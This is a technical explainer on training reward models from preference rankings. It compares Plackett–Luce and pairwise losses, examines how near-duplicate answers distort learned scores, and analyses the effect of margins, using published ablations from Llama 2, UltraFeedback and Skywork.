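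Under these assumptions, the estimated weights converge on the true ones whether the developer splits rankings into pairs or uses the full likelihood, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n rankings. The proven error bound for the full likelihood is worse by a factor of K², which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose analysis. They argue for the full likelihood because, as n approaches infinity, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood. Splitting into pairs is not maximum likelihood, because it treats overlapping comparisons as separate evidence.

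They checked this in a simulation with three random features, rankings of four and nine items, and 10 to 500 samples. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine items than with four.

How large is the advantage? Their variance formulas become simple when all K completions are equally good. Write H for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Up to a common factor, the variance from one ranking is then

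(K − 1)/(K − H) for the full likelihood, and 4(K + 1)/(3K) for pairs.

The two agree at K = 2. At K = 4 they are 1.57 and 1.67, so a developer who splits rankings into pairs needs about 6% more rankings for the same precision. This rises to 14% at K = 9 and approaches 33% for very long rankings. Unequal completions change these numbers, but modeling the whole ranking gives only a small gain at the list lengths annotators can handle, and it has no downside if the assumptions hold. The small gain fits the earlier finding in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* that treating the pairs as independent does about as well.

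The gain depends on having the full order. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves that if people only name the winner of each set, and choose as Plackett–Luce describes, a learner ranks the items no faster from larger sets than from pairs. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that full rankings are more work for annotators. That is a reason to collect shorter rankings, but it doesn't favor either loss, since both can use whatever rankings the developer already has.

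A more precise reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward model is trained on. This happens because an answer that rarely appears in the data can get a high score by luck. Their remedy is pessimism, which marks down answers that the data covers poorly, and they regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a rough version of it. The example applies to K-wise rankings too. Their efficiency result also doesn't cover networks whose features change during training or people whose rankings don't follow the Plackett–Luce model.

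### Near-duplicate answers

Plackett–Luce implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds of picking A over B don't depend on which other completions are available. Those odds are exp(r(A)) / exp(r(B)), because the terms for the other completions cancel out.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example about guessing someone's favourite pet. Half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so people split evenly when offered "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added, dog lovers still pick "dog", but cat lovers divide evenly between "cat" and "feline", and the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. A model fitted to these choices makes "dog" twice as strong as "cat", so it wrongly predicts that two thirds of people would pick "dog" over "cat" when offered only those two.

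Completions are prone to the same problem, since several samples from one language model often say nearly the same thing in different words.

Xu and colleagues tested this with a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. In 30% of cases it was told to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, and in 70% as someone who wanted to learn more. There were two training sets of 800 queries each. Queries in the first had one answer of each kind, and queries in the second had one concise answer and three informative ones. The simulated annotators picked an informative answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

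They trained reward models built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. With two answers per query, accuracy was around 70%, about the highest possible with these annotators. With four, it fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The reward model tended to score the concise answer higher even though most annotators disliked it.

The annotators in this experiment only picked a favourite, without ranking the other three answers, so the loss was just the first term of Plackett–Luce. It failed because the three informative answers shared 70% of the wins, about 23% each, while the one concise answer won 30%. The fitted model therefore gives the concise answer a 30/(30 + 23.3) = 56% chance of beating an informative one.

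Would full rankings fail in the same way? Suppose that 30% of annotators rank the concise answer first and 70% rank it last, that they order the three informative answers at random, and that the reward model gives those three the same score. In a straight comparison, 30% of people prefer the concise answer. With unlimited data, each method would learn the following:

| What annotators provide | Loss | Learned chance that concise beats informative |
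|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Bradley–Terry | 30% |
| Favourite of four | First Plackett–Luce term | 56% |
| Favourite of four | Split into winner–loser pairs | 56% |
| Full ranking of four | Split into all pairs | 30% |
| Full ranking of four | Plackett–Luce | 20% |

The reversal that Xu and colleagues found doesn't occur in full rankings with these numbers. Plackett–Luce gets the order right but exaggerates the preference. Splitting a full ranking into pairs gives the correct result, because adding a near-duplicate to the list doesn't change how often the concise answer ranks above any particular informative one.

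Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice among several answers into pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The third row shows one flaw, which is that a win for the concise answer produces three concise-over-informative pairs, while a win for an informative answer produces only one pair in the other direction. The conversion helps only if annotators have ranked all the answers.

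On full rankings, Plackett–Luce can still go against the majority, this time by scoring the answer without duplicates too low. Starting from equal scores, a completion gets a push of +0.75 when it comes first of four and −1.08 when it comes last. If a share q of annotators puts the concise answer first and everyone else puts it last, its score rises above the others only when 0.75q is greater than 1.08(1 − q), which requires q to exceed 59%. With 55% support, it would end up with the lower score. In a list of nine with eight near-duplicates, it would need 67%. With averaged pairs, the threshold stays at 50%. These lists are extreme, but they make averaged pairs seem the safer default for completions sampled from a single model, since the difference in efficiency is small.

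In the favourite-only setting, improving the language model can make the outcome worse. Xu and colleagues analyse a population with two types of people, each liking only its own kind of answer. If the language model writes the majority's kind 80% of the time, the majority's votes are spread over more answers. Their formula implies that with four answers per query, unless the majority is larger than about 66%, the trained policy will produce only the minority's kind as the data grows.

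Another option is to replace Plackett–Luce with a choice model that doesn't imply IIA. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) gives a framework for this when training a policy directly on rankings. The framework accepts any choice model that meets certain regularity conditions and fits it by maximum likelihood.

### Comparisons in practice

The best-known reward models trained with a K-wise loss are the two Starling models. Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using the full-ranking likelihood that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had analysed. Their rankings came from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of 183,000 prompts, which yields 3.8 million pairs according to The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The developers warn that the reward model probably shares GPT-4's biases,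 including a bias towards longer responses.

Zhu, Frick and colleagues also used Nectar to train a policy by reinforcement learning. They report that the policy scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of ten, compared with 7.81 for the model it started from. But GPT-4 grades MT-Bench, and it also ranked the training data.

Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in *Starling-RM-34B* that the larger Starling reward model had an average accuracy of 76.7% on tests of human preference, truthfulness and safety, against 73.8% for the smaller one. Both used the same loss, so the gain reflects a larger and different base model. The Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench* listed the Starling models first and fourth when its leaderboard launched, and mentioned the K-wise loss. The second and third models were DPO models with other base models and other data. To show that the loss helped, the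 results would have to include a Starling model trained on the same rankings split into pairs, and none of them do.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) ran that comparison in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, though for simulated robot arms, not chatbots. They had GPT-5.6 Luna rank images of a robot's attempts at a task by progress, three, four or five at a time. They trained one reward model with Plackett–Luce and another on all the pairs implied by such rankings, using the same number of queries for each. For two further baselines, GPT-5.6 Luna judged only two images at a time.

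In each of the three tasks, Plackett–Luce matched or beat the other methods in mean success rate with at least one of the three list lengths, and its best configuration reached 86%. However, choosing the best list length afterwards gives Plackett–Luce three chances, while the two-image baselines get one. Among methods that learned from preferences, either Plackett–Luce or the split rankings had the highest average in two tasks, and a two-image baseline had the highest in the third. The results favour asking for rankings in some tasks more clearly than they favour one loss over the other.

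Katkuri and colleagues also describe two theoretical papers whose results favor different approaches. Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into pairs took less computation and performed better in experiments than Plackett–Luce on the same rankings. Xu and Kankanhalli studied what happens when preferences are almost unanimous. Suppose 99% of people prefer A to B and 99% prefer C to B. Bradley–Terry then predicts an even split between A and C. If 99.9% prefer A to B instead, it predicts that 91% will prefer A to C. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to such small changes, although it has the same weakness.

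*LiPO* (2024) studied policies trained directly on rankings, without a reward model. It found that DPO improved when it had several ranked answers per prompt to learn from, even though it split each list into equally weighted pairs. A listwise method called LiPO-λ did better still, but not every listwise loss was effective.

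## What does a margin do to the loss?

Splitting a ranking into pairs and modelling it whole both use only the order of the completions. If annotators also indicate how much better one completion is, a developer can add that information as a margin m, a number subtracted from the reward gap:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m).

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open language models, proposed this loss for reward models. Meta removed the margin for the next generation, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The formula moves the Bradley–Terry curve m units to the right, so a pair with a score gap of 3 and a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores and no margin.

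The push on the gap, which was σ(−Δ), becomes σ(m − Δ):

| Gap Δ | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A margin makes little difference to pairs that the model gets badly wrong, because the push on them is already close to its maximum of 1. It mostly affects pairs that are already in the right order. When the score difference is far above the margin, the push is about e^m times what it would be without the margin, or 2.7 times for m = 1 and 20 times for m = 3.

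*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which compares several ways to use preference strength, warns that a margin can give correctly ranked pairs a high loss, which could move the model away from predictions it already gets right. For example, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1 and a margin of 3 has a loss of 2.13, the same as a wrongly ranked pair with a gap of −1 and a margin of 1. This can't happen on the pair itself, because its loss always pushes the gap in the right direction. But widening one correct gap can disturb another, because all pairs share the network's parameters.

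### Choosing the margin

The simplest choice is to use the same margin m for every pair. A constant margin pushes the reward gap wider across all pairs, regardless of how strong each preference is.

If annotators rate each completion separately, the margin can be the difference between the ratings. In Lambert's example, a chosen completion rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 give m = 3. The reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023) used this rule, with m = 0 for datasets that had only rankings. Its developers rescaled the margins to lie between 0 and 1 because the datasets used different rating scales, which could make training unstable. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) apply the same idea to DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They set m to α × f(difference in scores), where f is an increasing function and α scales the margin.

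Annotators may instead label the strength of each comparison directly. Llama 2's developers assigned margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the labels "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure", and also tried margins a third as large. They chose both sets by hand. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses 10, 3 and 1 for its three levels. It calls these numbers margins, but they are weights because it multiplies the loss by them. Subtracting 10 from the gap would be a far more drastic change than multiplying the loss by 10. A later section covers weights.

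Training can't learn m by minimizing this loss. The derivative with respect to m is σ(m − Δ), which is always positive, so training would keep lowering m forever to reduce the loss. This happens because a margin only sets a lower limit on the gap. A pair labelled "slightly better" has almost no loss at a gap of 10, even though such a large gap contradicts the label.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises margins for lacking any model of how annotators choose a strength label. It uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, in which each label corresponds to a range of gaps. For a pair labelled "slightly better", a gap above or below that label's range counts as an error, and training can learn the boundaries between ranges.

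### Logistic and hinge losses

The logistic loss keeps pushing the gap Δ wider after it reaches the margin m, with a force of 0.50 at the margin and 0.12 two points beyond it. The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), which comes from an older kind of classifier called a support vector machine, pushes with a constant force of 1 until the gap reaches m and then stops.

The hinge loss needs a margin. With m = 0, a reward model could reach a loss of zero by giving every completion the same score. The logistic loss has no such problem, because it pushes two equal scores apart even without a margin.

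Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare these losses as ways of training a policy directly on preferences in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. They note that when a model can rank every training pair correctly, the logistic loss pushes the gaps towards infinity. The hinge loss avoids this, as does a squared loss such as (Δ − m)², which pulls a gap back if it exceeds m. Adding a margin to the logistic loss makes the gaps grow faster but doesn't limit them.

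### When annotators disagree

Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer A to B and that every label has a margin of 1. The average loss for the pair is

−0.75 log σ(Δ − 1) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ − 1),

where Δ is A's score minus B's. More generally, if a share q prefers A and every label has margin m, the two pushes balance when

q σ(m − Δ) = (1 − q) σ(m + Δ).

For q = 0.75 and m = 1, the solution is Δ ≈ 1.78, whereas Bradley–Terry gives log 3 ≈ 1.10. Anyone who read 1.78 as log odds would conclude that 86% of people prefer A. With m = 3, they would conclude that 98% do.

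| Share preferring A | Bradley–Terry | Logistic, m = 1 | Logistic, m = 3 | Hinge, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 | 1 |

Under the hinge loss, a 51% majority produces the same gap between two responses' scores as a 90% majority. The logistic loss with a margin still gives larger majorities wider gaps, but it widens the gaps for narrow majorities by the largest factor. Compared with no margin, a margin of 3 makes the gap about ten times as wide for a 51% majority and only 2.3 times as wide for a 90% majority. A stronger KL penalty during PPO can compensate for doubling all the scores, but not for widening some gaps more than others.

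A result by Amini and colleagues helps to explain why the margin distorts the scores. It assumes that an annotator's impression of each completion is its score plus random noise, and that the annotator picks the completion with the better impression. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Amini and colleagues show that σ(Δ − m) is then the probability that the annotator's impression of the chosen completion is better than that of the other by more than m.

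If A and B are equally good and m = 1, A wins by more than 1 in 27% of judgements, B does in another 27%, and neither does in the remaining 46%. But annotators who have to pick a winner also pick one in these close calls, and a loss with a constant margin treats each close call as a win by more than 1. As a result, whenever one completion wins most of the judgements, the fitted gap is too large.

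With a constant margin, developers can recover the original odds. Rearranging the balance condition gives

log(q / (1 − q)) = log σ(m + Δ) − log σ(m − Δ),

which turns 1.78 back into 1.10. This doesn't work when the margin varies from pair to pair, since a new pair has no strength label. Developers would then have to compare the gaps with people's choices on held-out pairs and fit a conversion. The plain loss needs no conversion in principle: if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, as Tang and colleagues point out, the best-fitting scores equal the true ones up to a constant.

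Margins based on strength labels can change which completion gets the higher score, which a constant margin never does in the table. Suppose that 60% of annotators find A negligibly better (m = 0) and 40% find B significantly better (m = 3). The loss is then lowest at Δ ≈ −0.48, so B gets the higher score. A developer may want this if a mild loss for the majority matters less than a large gain for the minority, but it will still lower the reward model's held-out accuracy.

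### How large is a margin of 3?

Whether a margin of 3 is large depends on how far apart the scores usually are. When annotators disagree, the plain loss provides a natural unit, because the gap between two scores is the log odds that an annotator prefers the higher-scored response. If every pair were equally contentious, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would mean that about 84% of them preferred the same response in each pair. The gap would then be 1.6, and a margin of 3 would be nearly twice that.

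However, most preference pairs have only one label, and a large network can eventually fit almost all of them. The data then no longer determine the scale. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies this for linear models that can classify every training example correctly. The logistic loss approaches its minimum only as the model's outputs grow without limit, so their size depends on when training stops.

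The simplest case is a single pair whose gap starts at zero and changes only in response to its own push. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In the limit of small steps, the gap satisfies

Δ + exp(Δ − m) = t + exp(−m).

At t = 100, the gap is 4.6 without a margin and 7.5 with m = 3. At t = 10,000, the gaps are 9.2 and 12.2. The margin adds about 3 both times, which is a smaller fraction of the gap at the later time. A margin of 3 has roughly the same effect on this pair as training for 20 times as long.

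Developers of classifiers use similar offsets to protect rare classes, and research on these offsets also finds that their effect fades. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) argues that additive offsets can help early in training but that multiplicative ones are needed once the model fits all its training data. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) proves that, in a linear model on separable data, gradient descent ends up in the same direction with or without additive offsets. Preference margins vary by pair rather than by class, but they too only multiply the shrinking gradient by a constant. However, reward models are usually trained for a single epoch, which ends while margins still have an effect.

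Xie and colleagues found that pairs with similar internal representations get smaller updates, which implies that the same margin is harder to reach for two nearly identical answers than for two very different ones. A penalty on large scores, like the one in *Cheems*, also makes a given margin harder to reach. In DPO, the gap is β times a difference of log-ratios, so at β = 0.1 a margin of 1 corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 10. To reach it, the policy would have to raise the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000.

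Learning the boundaries between strength labels doesn't stop scores from growing. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair is in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and boundaries by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. When they trained without a penalty on the boundaries, the scores kept growing. With a penalty, scores on held-out data settled at about 0 to 2 for chosen completions and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

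Scale also complicates one of their comparisons. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors, scoring the wrong answer 3.8 points too high on average. Their ordinal model made 282 errors, averaging 0.5 points. The 87% reduction in average error size depends on the scale of each model's scores, although the drop in the number of errors does not. A model whose scores are closer together will make smaller errors even if it ranks answers no more accurately. Dividing each error by the model's typical gap between scores would give a fairer comparison.

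The same division helps in choosing m. A developer can first train without a margin, find the median gap on held-out pairs, and express the margin as a fraction of it. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) describes the best margin as a balance between separating good answers from bad ones and overly penalising subtle differences. The best margin is likely to change with a new base model or a longer training run, even if the annotators and labels stay the same.

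### Margins along a ranking

Rating differences are always consistent with one another. If A, B and C have ratings of 5, 3 and 2, the margins are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 3 for A over C, which is the sum of the other two. Scores equal to the ratings would match all three margins exactly. In the grouped loss from earlier, this takes one extra line:

```python
m = ratings[i] - ratings[j]   # ratings of this prompt's completions
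per_prompt.append(-F.logsigmoid(r[i] - r[j] - m).mean())
```

These margins also change how much each pair matters. Take four completions with ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and suppose the reward model's scores already equal the ratings. Without margins, each pair of neighbouring completions gets a push of 0.27, and the best and worst pair gets 0.05. With margins, every pair gets 0.50, so the easy comparison between best and worst has as much influence as the hard ones between neighbours. This fits Llama 2's finding that a larger margin helped on clearly different answers and hurt on similar ones.

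Strength labels given separately to each pair need not add up. Suppose an annotator finds A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A significantly better than C. Llama 2's larger margins are then 1, 1 and 3, and no set of scores has exactly those gaps. If the reward model currently gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, the pushes are:

| Pair | Gap Δ | Margin m | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
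| A over B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A over C | 2 | 3 | 0.73 |

A moves up and C moves down, each with a force of 1.23. B doesn't move, because its win over C and its loss to A cancel. So the label on A and C also widens the two "slight" gaps, which must average 1.5 for A and C to be 3 apart.

The labels don't conflict in the logistic loss, because margins are only lower limits. Scores of 3, 1.5 and 0 satisfy all three, and so do 3, 2 and 0. The hinge loss would be zero for either set, while the logistic loss would keep pushing the scores apart. A squared loss treats the margins as exact targets, which can't all be met, so its minimum is at gaps of 1.33, 1.33 and 2.67. As long as the preferences don't form a cycle, wide enough gaps can satisfy any set of lower limits. However, "slightly better" no longer corresponds to the same gap everywhere. The two slight gaps have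 to average at least 1.5 here, but a gap of 1 would be enough for a prompt with only two answers.

A constant margin has a similar problem even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 90% prefer A to C. The plain loss gives reward gaps of 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20, and the third is the sum of the first two. With m = 1, the gaps that minimize the loss on each pair separately are 1.78, 1.78 and 3.10. No set of rewards can produce all three, because the first two sum to 3.56. Training on all three pairs with equal weight would give gaps of about 1.67, 1.67 and 3.34.

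### Pairs with the wrong label

Suppose the reward model correctly scores A two points above B, but an annotator clicks the wrong button and marks B as significantly better. For this comparison Δ = −2. The push towards the wrong answer is 0.88 without a margin and 0.99 with m = 3, so the margin hardly matters at first. It matters more later. Once training has put B one point ahead, the push is still 0.88 with the margin, compared with 0.27 without it. A large margin therefore pushes the network harder to memorise the mistake.

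If many annotators judge the same pair, or the network treats many similar pairs alike, the margin also strengthens the correct labels. At a gap of 2 in the right direction, a correct label pushes with a force of only 0.12 under the plain loss, so it takes more than seven correct labels to balance one wrong one. With m = 3 on every label, a correct label pushes with a force of 0.73 and a wrong one with 0.99, so three correct labels outweigh two wrong ones. A mistaken "significantly better" on an unusual pair is the most harmful case, because few other comparisons push the other way.

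## Does a margin make reward models more accurate?

The margin Meta introduced with Llama 2 raised one reward model's accuracy by about half a percentage point. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, and the best open reward models of 2025 didn't use one. But few developers tested a margin based on preference strength before leaving it out, so there is little evidence against margins either.

### Llama 2's test

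Llama 2's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and used one of four labels to show how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It then trained three versions of the helpfulness reward model, one without a margin, one with small margins and one with large margins. The table shows each version's accuracy in percent, as reported in *Llama 2*, with the margins for the four labels in brackets.

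| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Both sets of margins raised accuracy most on the clearest pairs. The small margins also raised it by half a point on near-equal pairs, even though m was 0 there, which left the loss function unchanged. Either what the reward model learned from the other pairs carried over, or the gain was due to chance.

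The report gives no error bars and no exact size for the test set. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so there were at most about 14,000 test pairs, and half a point is at most about 70 of them. If two equally good versions of the reward model disagreed on 10% of the pairs, or 1,400, their numbers of correct answers would typically differ by about √1,400 ≈ 37. With 20% disagreement, the difference would be about 53. A difference of 70 is therefore suggestive but could be chance, especially since training the same model twice also gives slightly different results. The 0.1-point difference between small and large margins is about 14 pairs, too few to show which is better.

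The gain on "significantly better" pairs is stronger evidence. At most a third of the test pairs can have had this label, because otherwise the overall accuracy without a margin would have been above 62.5%. If there were 4,600 such pairs, the model trained with large margins got 74 more right than the model trained without a margin. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 21 if the two models disagreed on 10% of the pairs. With fewer pairs, the evidence would be weaker. Meta considers accuracy on clearly different answers the most important for improving the chat model.

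Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the strength labels, since any margin acts somewhat like longer training. The ablation doesn't include a run with the same margin on every pair, which would have separated this effect from that of the labels.

### Two clusters of scores

Meta also plotted the scores the three versions gave the test responses. With a margin, the scores split into a high cluster and a low one, and the large margins made the split more pronounced. *Llama 2* says that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards, and suggests more work on calibrating rewards.

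Part of the split could come from the way the scores are plotted. Elsewhere in its report, Meta applies the logistic function to the scores, which puts them between 0 and 1. Scores of −1 and 1 become 0.27 and 0.73, while scores of −3 and 3 become 0.05 and 0.95. If the plot uses these transformed scores, stretching the original scores would alone push the plotted scores toward 0 and 1.

If the original scores do form two clusters, PPO would give the policy a large reward for moving an answer from the low cluster to the high one, but very little for improving an answer already in the high one. Best-of-n selection would not be affected as long as the order within each cluster was still right. Meta used only a related method, rejection sampling, to train the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat, and added PPO after that. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring of several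 answers.

Meta also had three people rate each answer in a set on a seven-point scale, and found that its reward models were well calibrated overall, since better-rated answers had higher average scores. The scores could still form two clusters, because the average would also rise if better answers landed in the high cluster more often.

### Why did Llama 3 drop the margin?

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta kept the Llama 2 objective but removed the margin because its benefit had diminished as the data grew. Meta published no figures, so it is unclear whether the benefit shrank or disappeared.

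Several explanations are possible, all of them inferences. One is that a large set of comparisons without strength labels already contains information about preference strength. Llama 2's annotators agreed more often when the two answers were clearly different. The plain loss turns higher agreement into a wider gap between the two scores, so with enough data the reward model will score clearly different answers further apart even without a margin. The strength labels would then help mainly when data is scarce.

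Another possible explanation is that the margin affected a shrinking share of the data. Near-equal pairs have a margin of 0, and their share rose sharply in Llama 2's later batches while the share of "significantly better" pairs fell, because the improved models more often produced two good answers. The later batches were also the largest, and the last three supplied 45% of all comparisons.

The ablation allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose the four labels, from strongest to weakest, make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the test pairs. If the gain for each label stays as Meta measured it, large margins improve overall accuracy by 0.4 points and small ones by 0.6. With shares of 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%, the gain from large margins falls to 0.2 points, but small margins still add almost 0.6. The shift towards near-equal pairs could therefore explain why large margins stopped helping,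 but not why Meta would give up small ones.

A more basic problem with this explanation is that Meta discarded pairs with similar answers before training Llama 3's reward model, keeping only those labelled "significantly better" or "better". Near-equal pairs could therefore have reduced the margin's benefit only in earlier experiments.

The filtering may have made the margin less useful. Under Llama 2's large margins, the two remaining labels have margins of 3 and 2, so the margin would have been nearly constant. It would have widened the score gaps for all pairs while giving the reward model little information about which preferences were stronger.

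Llama 3's data also contained some rankings of three answers. After choosing the better of two answers, annotators sometimes improved it, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback to revise it. The edited answer then ranked above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. The strength label described only the preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, so a margin for the edited answer over the chosen one would have needed a separate rule.

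Meta put each prompt and its two or three answers into one row of training text, with the answers in random order. The usual method gives each answer its own row, with a copy of the prompt and any earlier conversation, so using a single row avoids processing that shared text several times. Meta calls this an approximation to the usual method, probably because a language model processes text from left to right, which lets one answer influence the score of the next. The random order at least stops the reward model from learning that the best answer always comes first. In Meta's ablations, combining the answers in one row made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

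### UltraRM used a margin without testing it

UltraRM, the reward model in *UltraFeedback*, set its margins from differences in ratings that GPT-4 had given. Its developers trained three versions of the 13-billion-parameter model, all with a margin:

| Training data | Average accuracy on four human preference datasets |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback with averaged ratings for four qualities, plus other datasets | 71.0% |
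| UltraFeedback with one overall rating, plus other datasets | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback alone | 66.8% |

The first two versions come closest to a test of the margin, because they use different ratings and therefore different margins. But the ratings also determine which answer counts as chosen. GPT-4 also saw all the answers to a prompt together when rating the four qualities, but only one at a time when giving the overall rating. Any of these could have caused the 1.1-point difference. UltraRM was more accurate than the other open reward models in its comparison, but there was no version trained on the same pairs with m = 0, so we can't tell whether the margin helped.

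### Skywork's comparison of losses

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared eight losses by using each to train a reward model from Google's 27-billion-parameter language model, Gemma 2. They trained on about 80,000 pairs and tested the reward models on RewardBench. The table shows five of the eight losses.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
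| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Margin MSE | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |

Two of these losses, the hinge loss and margin MSE, have a margin. Margin MSE is the squared loss (Δ − m)². Focal loss has no margin. It multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by (1 − σ(Δ))^γ, where γ is a positive constant, which reduces the influence of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A margin does roughly the opposite, but focal loss also failed to improve the average.

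Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain loss is best overall, but its lead comes entirely from the Chat category. It averages 93.2 over the other three categories, compared with 93.4 for focal loss and 93.6 for the temperature version.

The temperature version gives a rough idea of how much these results can vary for unimportant reasons. It divides each gap by a constant T before computing the loss. This only changes the unit of the scores, because a model whose scores were T times as large would have exactly the same loss. It can still affect training, for example by changing the effective learning rate. This version scored 1.5 points lower than the plain loss on Chat and 0.7 points higher on Safety. The hinge loss differs from the plain loss by similar amounts, so its lower average is weak evidence that a margin does harm. The 5.6-point drop on Chat with margin MSE is stronger evidence.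 That loss gives easy and difficult pairs the same target gap, which may be why it did badly.

Changes to the data had larger effects. When Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs, it scored 88.1, 5.7 points lower than with their own smaller dataset. They also found that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. Removing these prompts unexpectedly raised the score from 93.8 to 94.3, as much as the difference between the plain and hinge losses.

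The comparison provides little evidence about Llama 2's method, because m was the same for every pair and none of the eight losses was the logistic loss with a margin. Liu and colleagues could have tested margins based on preference strength, because about 81% of their pairs came from datasets with ratings or scores for the individual answers, although human ratings covered only 9%. They used these ratings and scores to select pairs and decide which answer was better.

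### What developers use now

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which has no margin. Seven of them used 26 million pairs checked by people and language models, and the best of these, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The eighth, an experimental model of the same size, also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed and averaged 88.6. The best earlier open model in their comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. A strong reward model therefore doesn't need a margin. We don't know whether a margin would have improved these models, because the main ablations test the data and how people labelled it. In one, a stricter labelling procedure that let annotators use search engines and other tools raised the average score from 71.0 to 74.2.

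They also compared existing reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Their original model, trained with the plain loss, had the highest average, ahead of every model with a modified loss. They caution that this may not hold for other model families. The differences can also be very small, as with LDL-Reward, another of these models, which averaged 71.0 to the original's 71.2. The models also came from different teams, so they may have differed in more than the loss.

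The same report casts doubt on RewardBench as a way to choose between losses. As models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, their scores on other benchmarks did not consistently rise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a human preference dataset from NVIDIA, adds that formatting gives away the answer to some RewardBench questions. In some mathematics questions, for example, only the correct answer is in a box. In the 2024 Skywork comparison, the models trained with all but one of the losses scored above 92, in the range where RewardBench is least informative.

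NVIDIA's reward models use preference strength as a weight on the loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* chose this scaled loss because it had beaten both the plain loss and a margin in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and did not repeat the comparison. Its data also show a problem with assigning a fixed margin to each label. Annotators from one company mostly expressed strong preferences, while those from another, who worked on the multilingual data, more often chose labels near the middle of the scale. The difference may reflect their training or the difficulty of the prompts. If it reflects training, fixed margins would turn one company's labelling habits into wider reward gaps.

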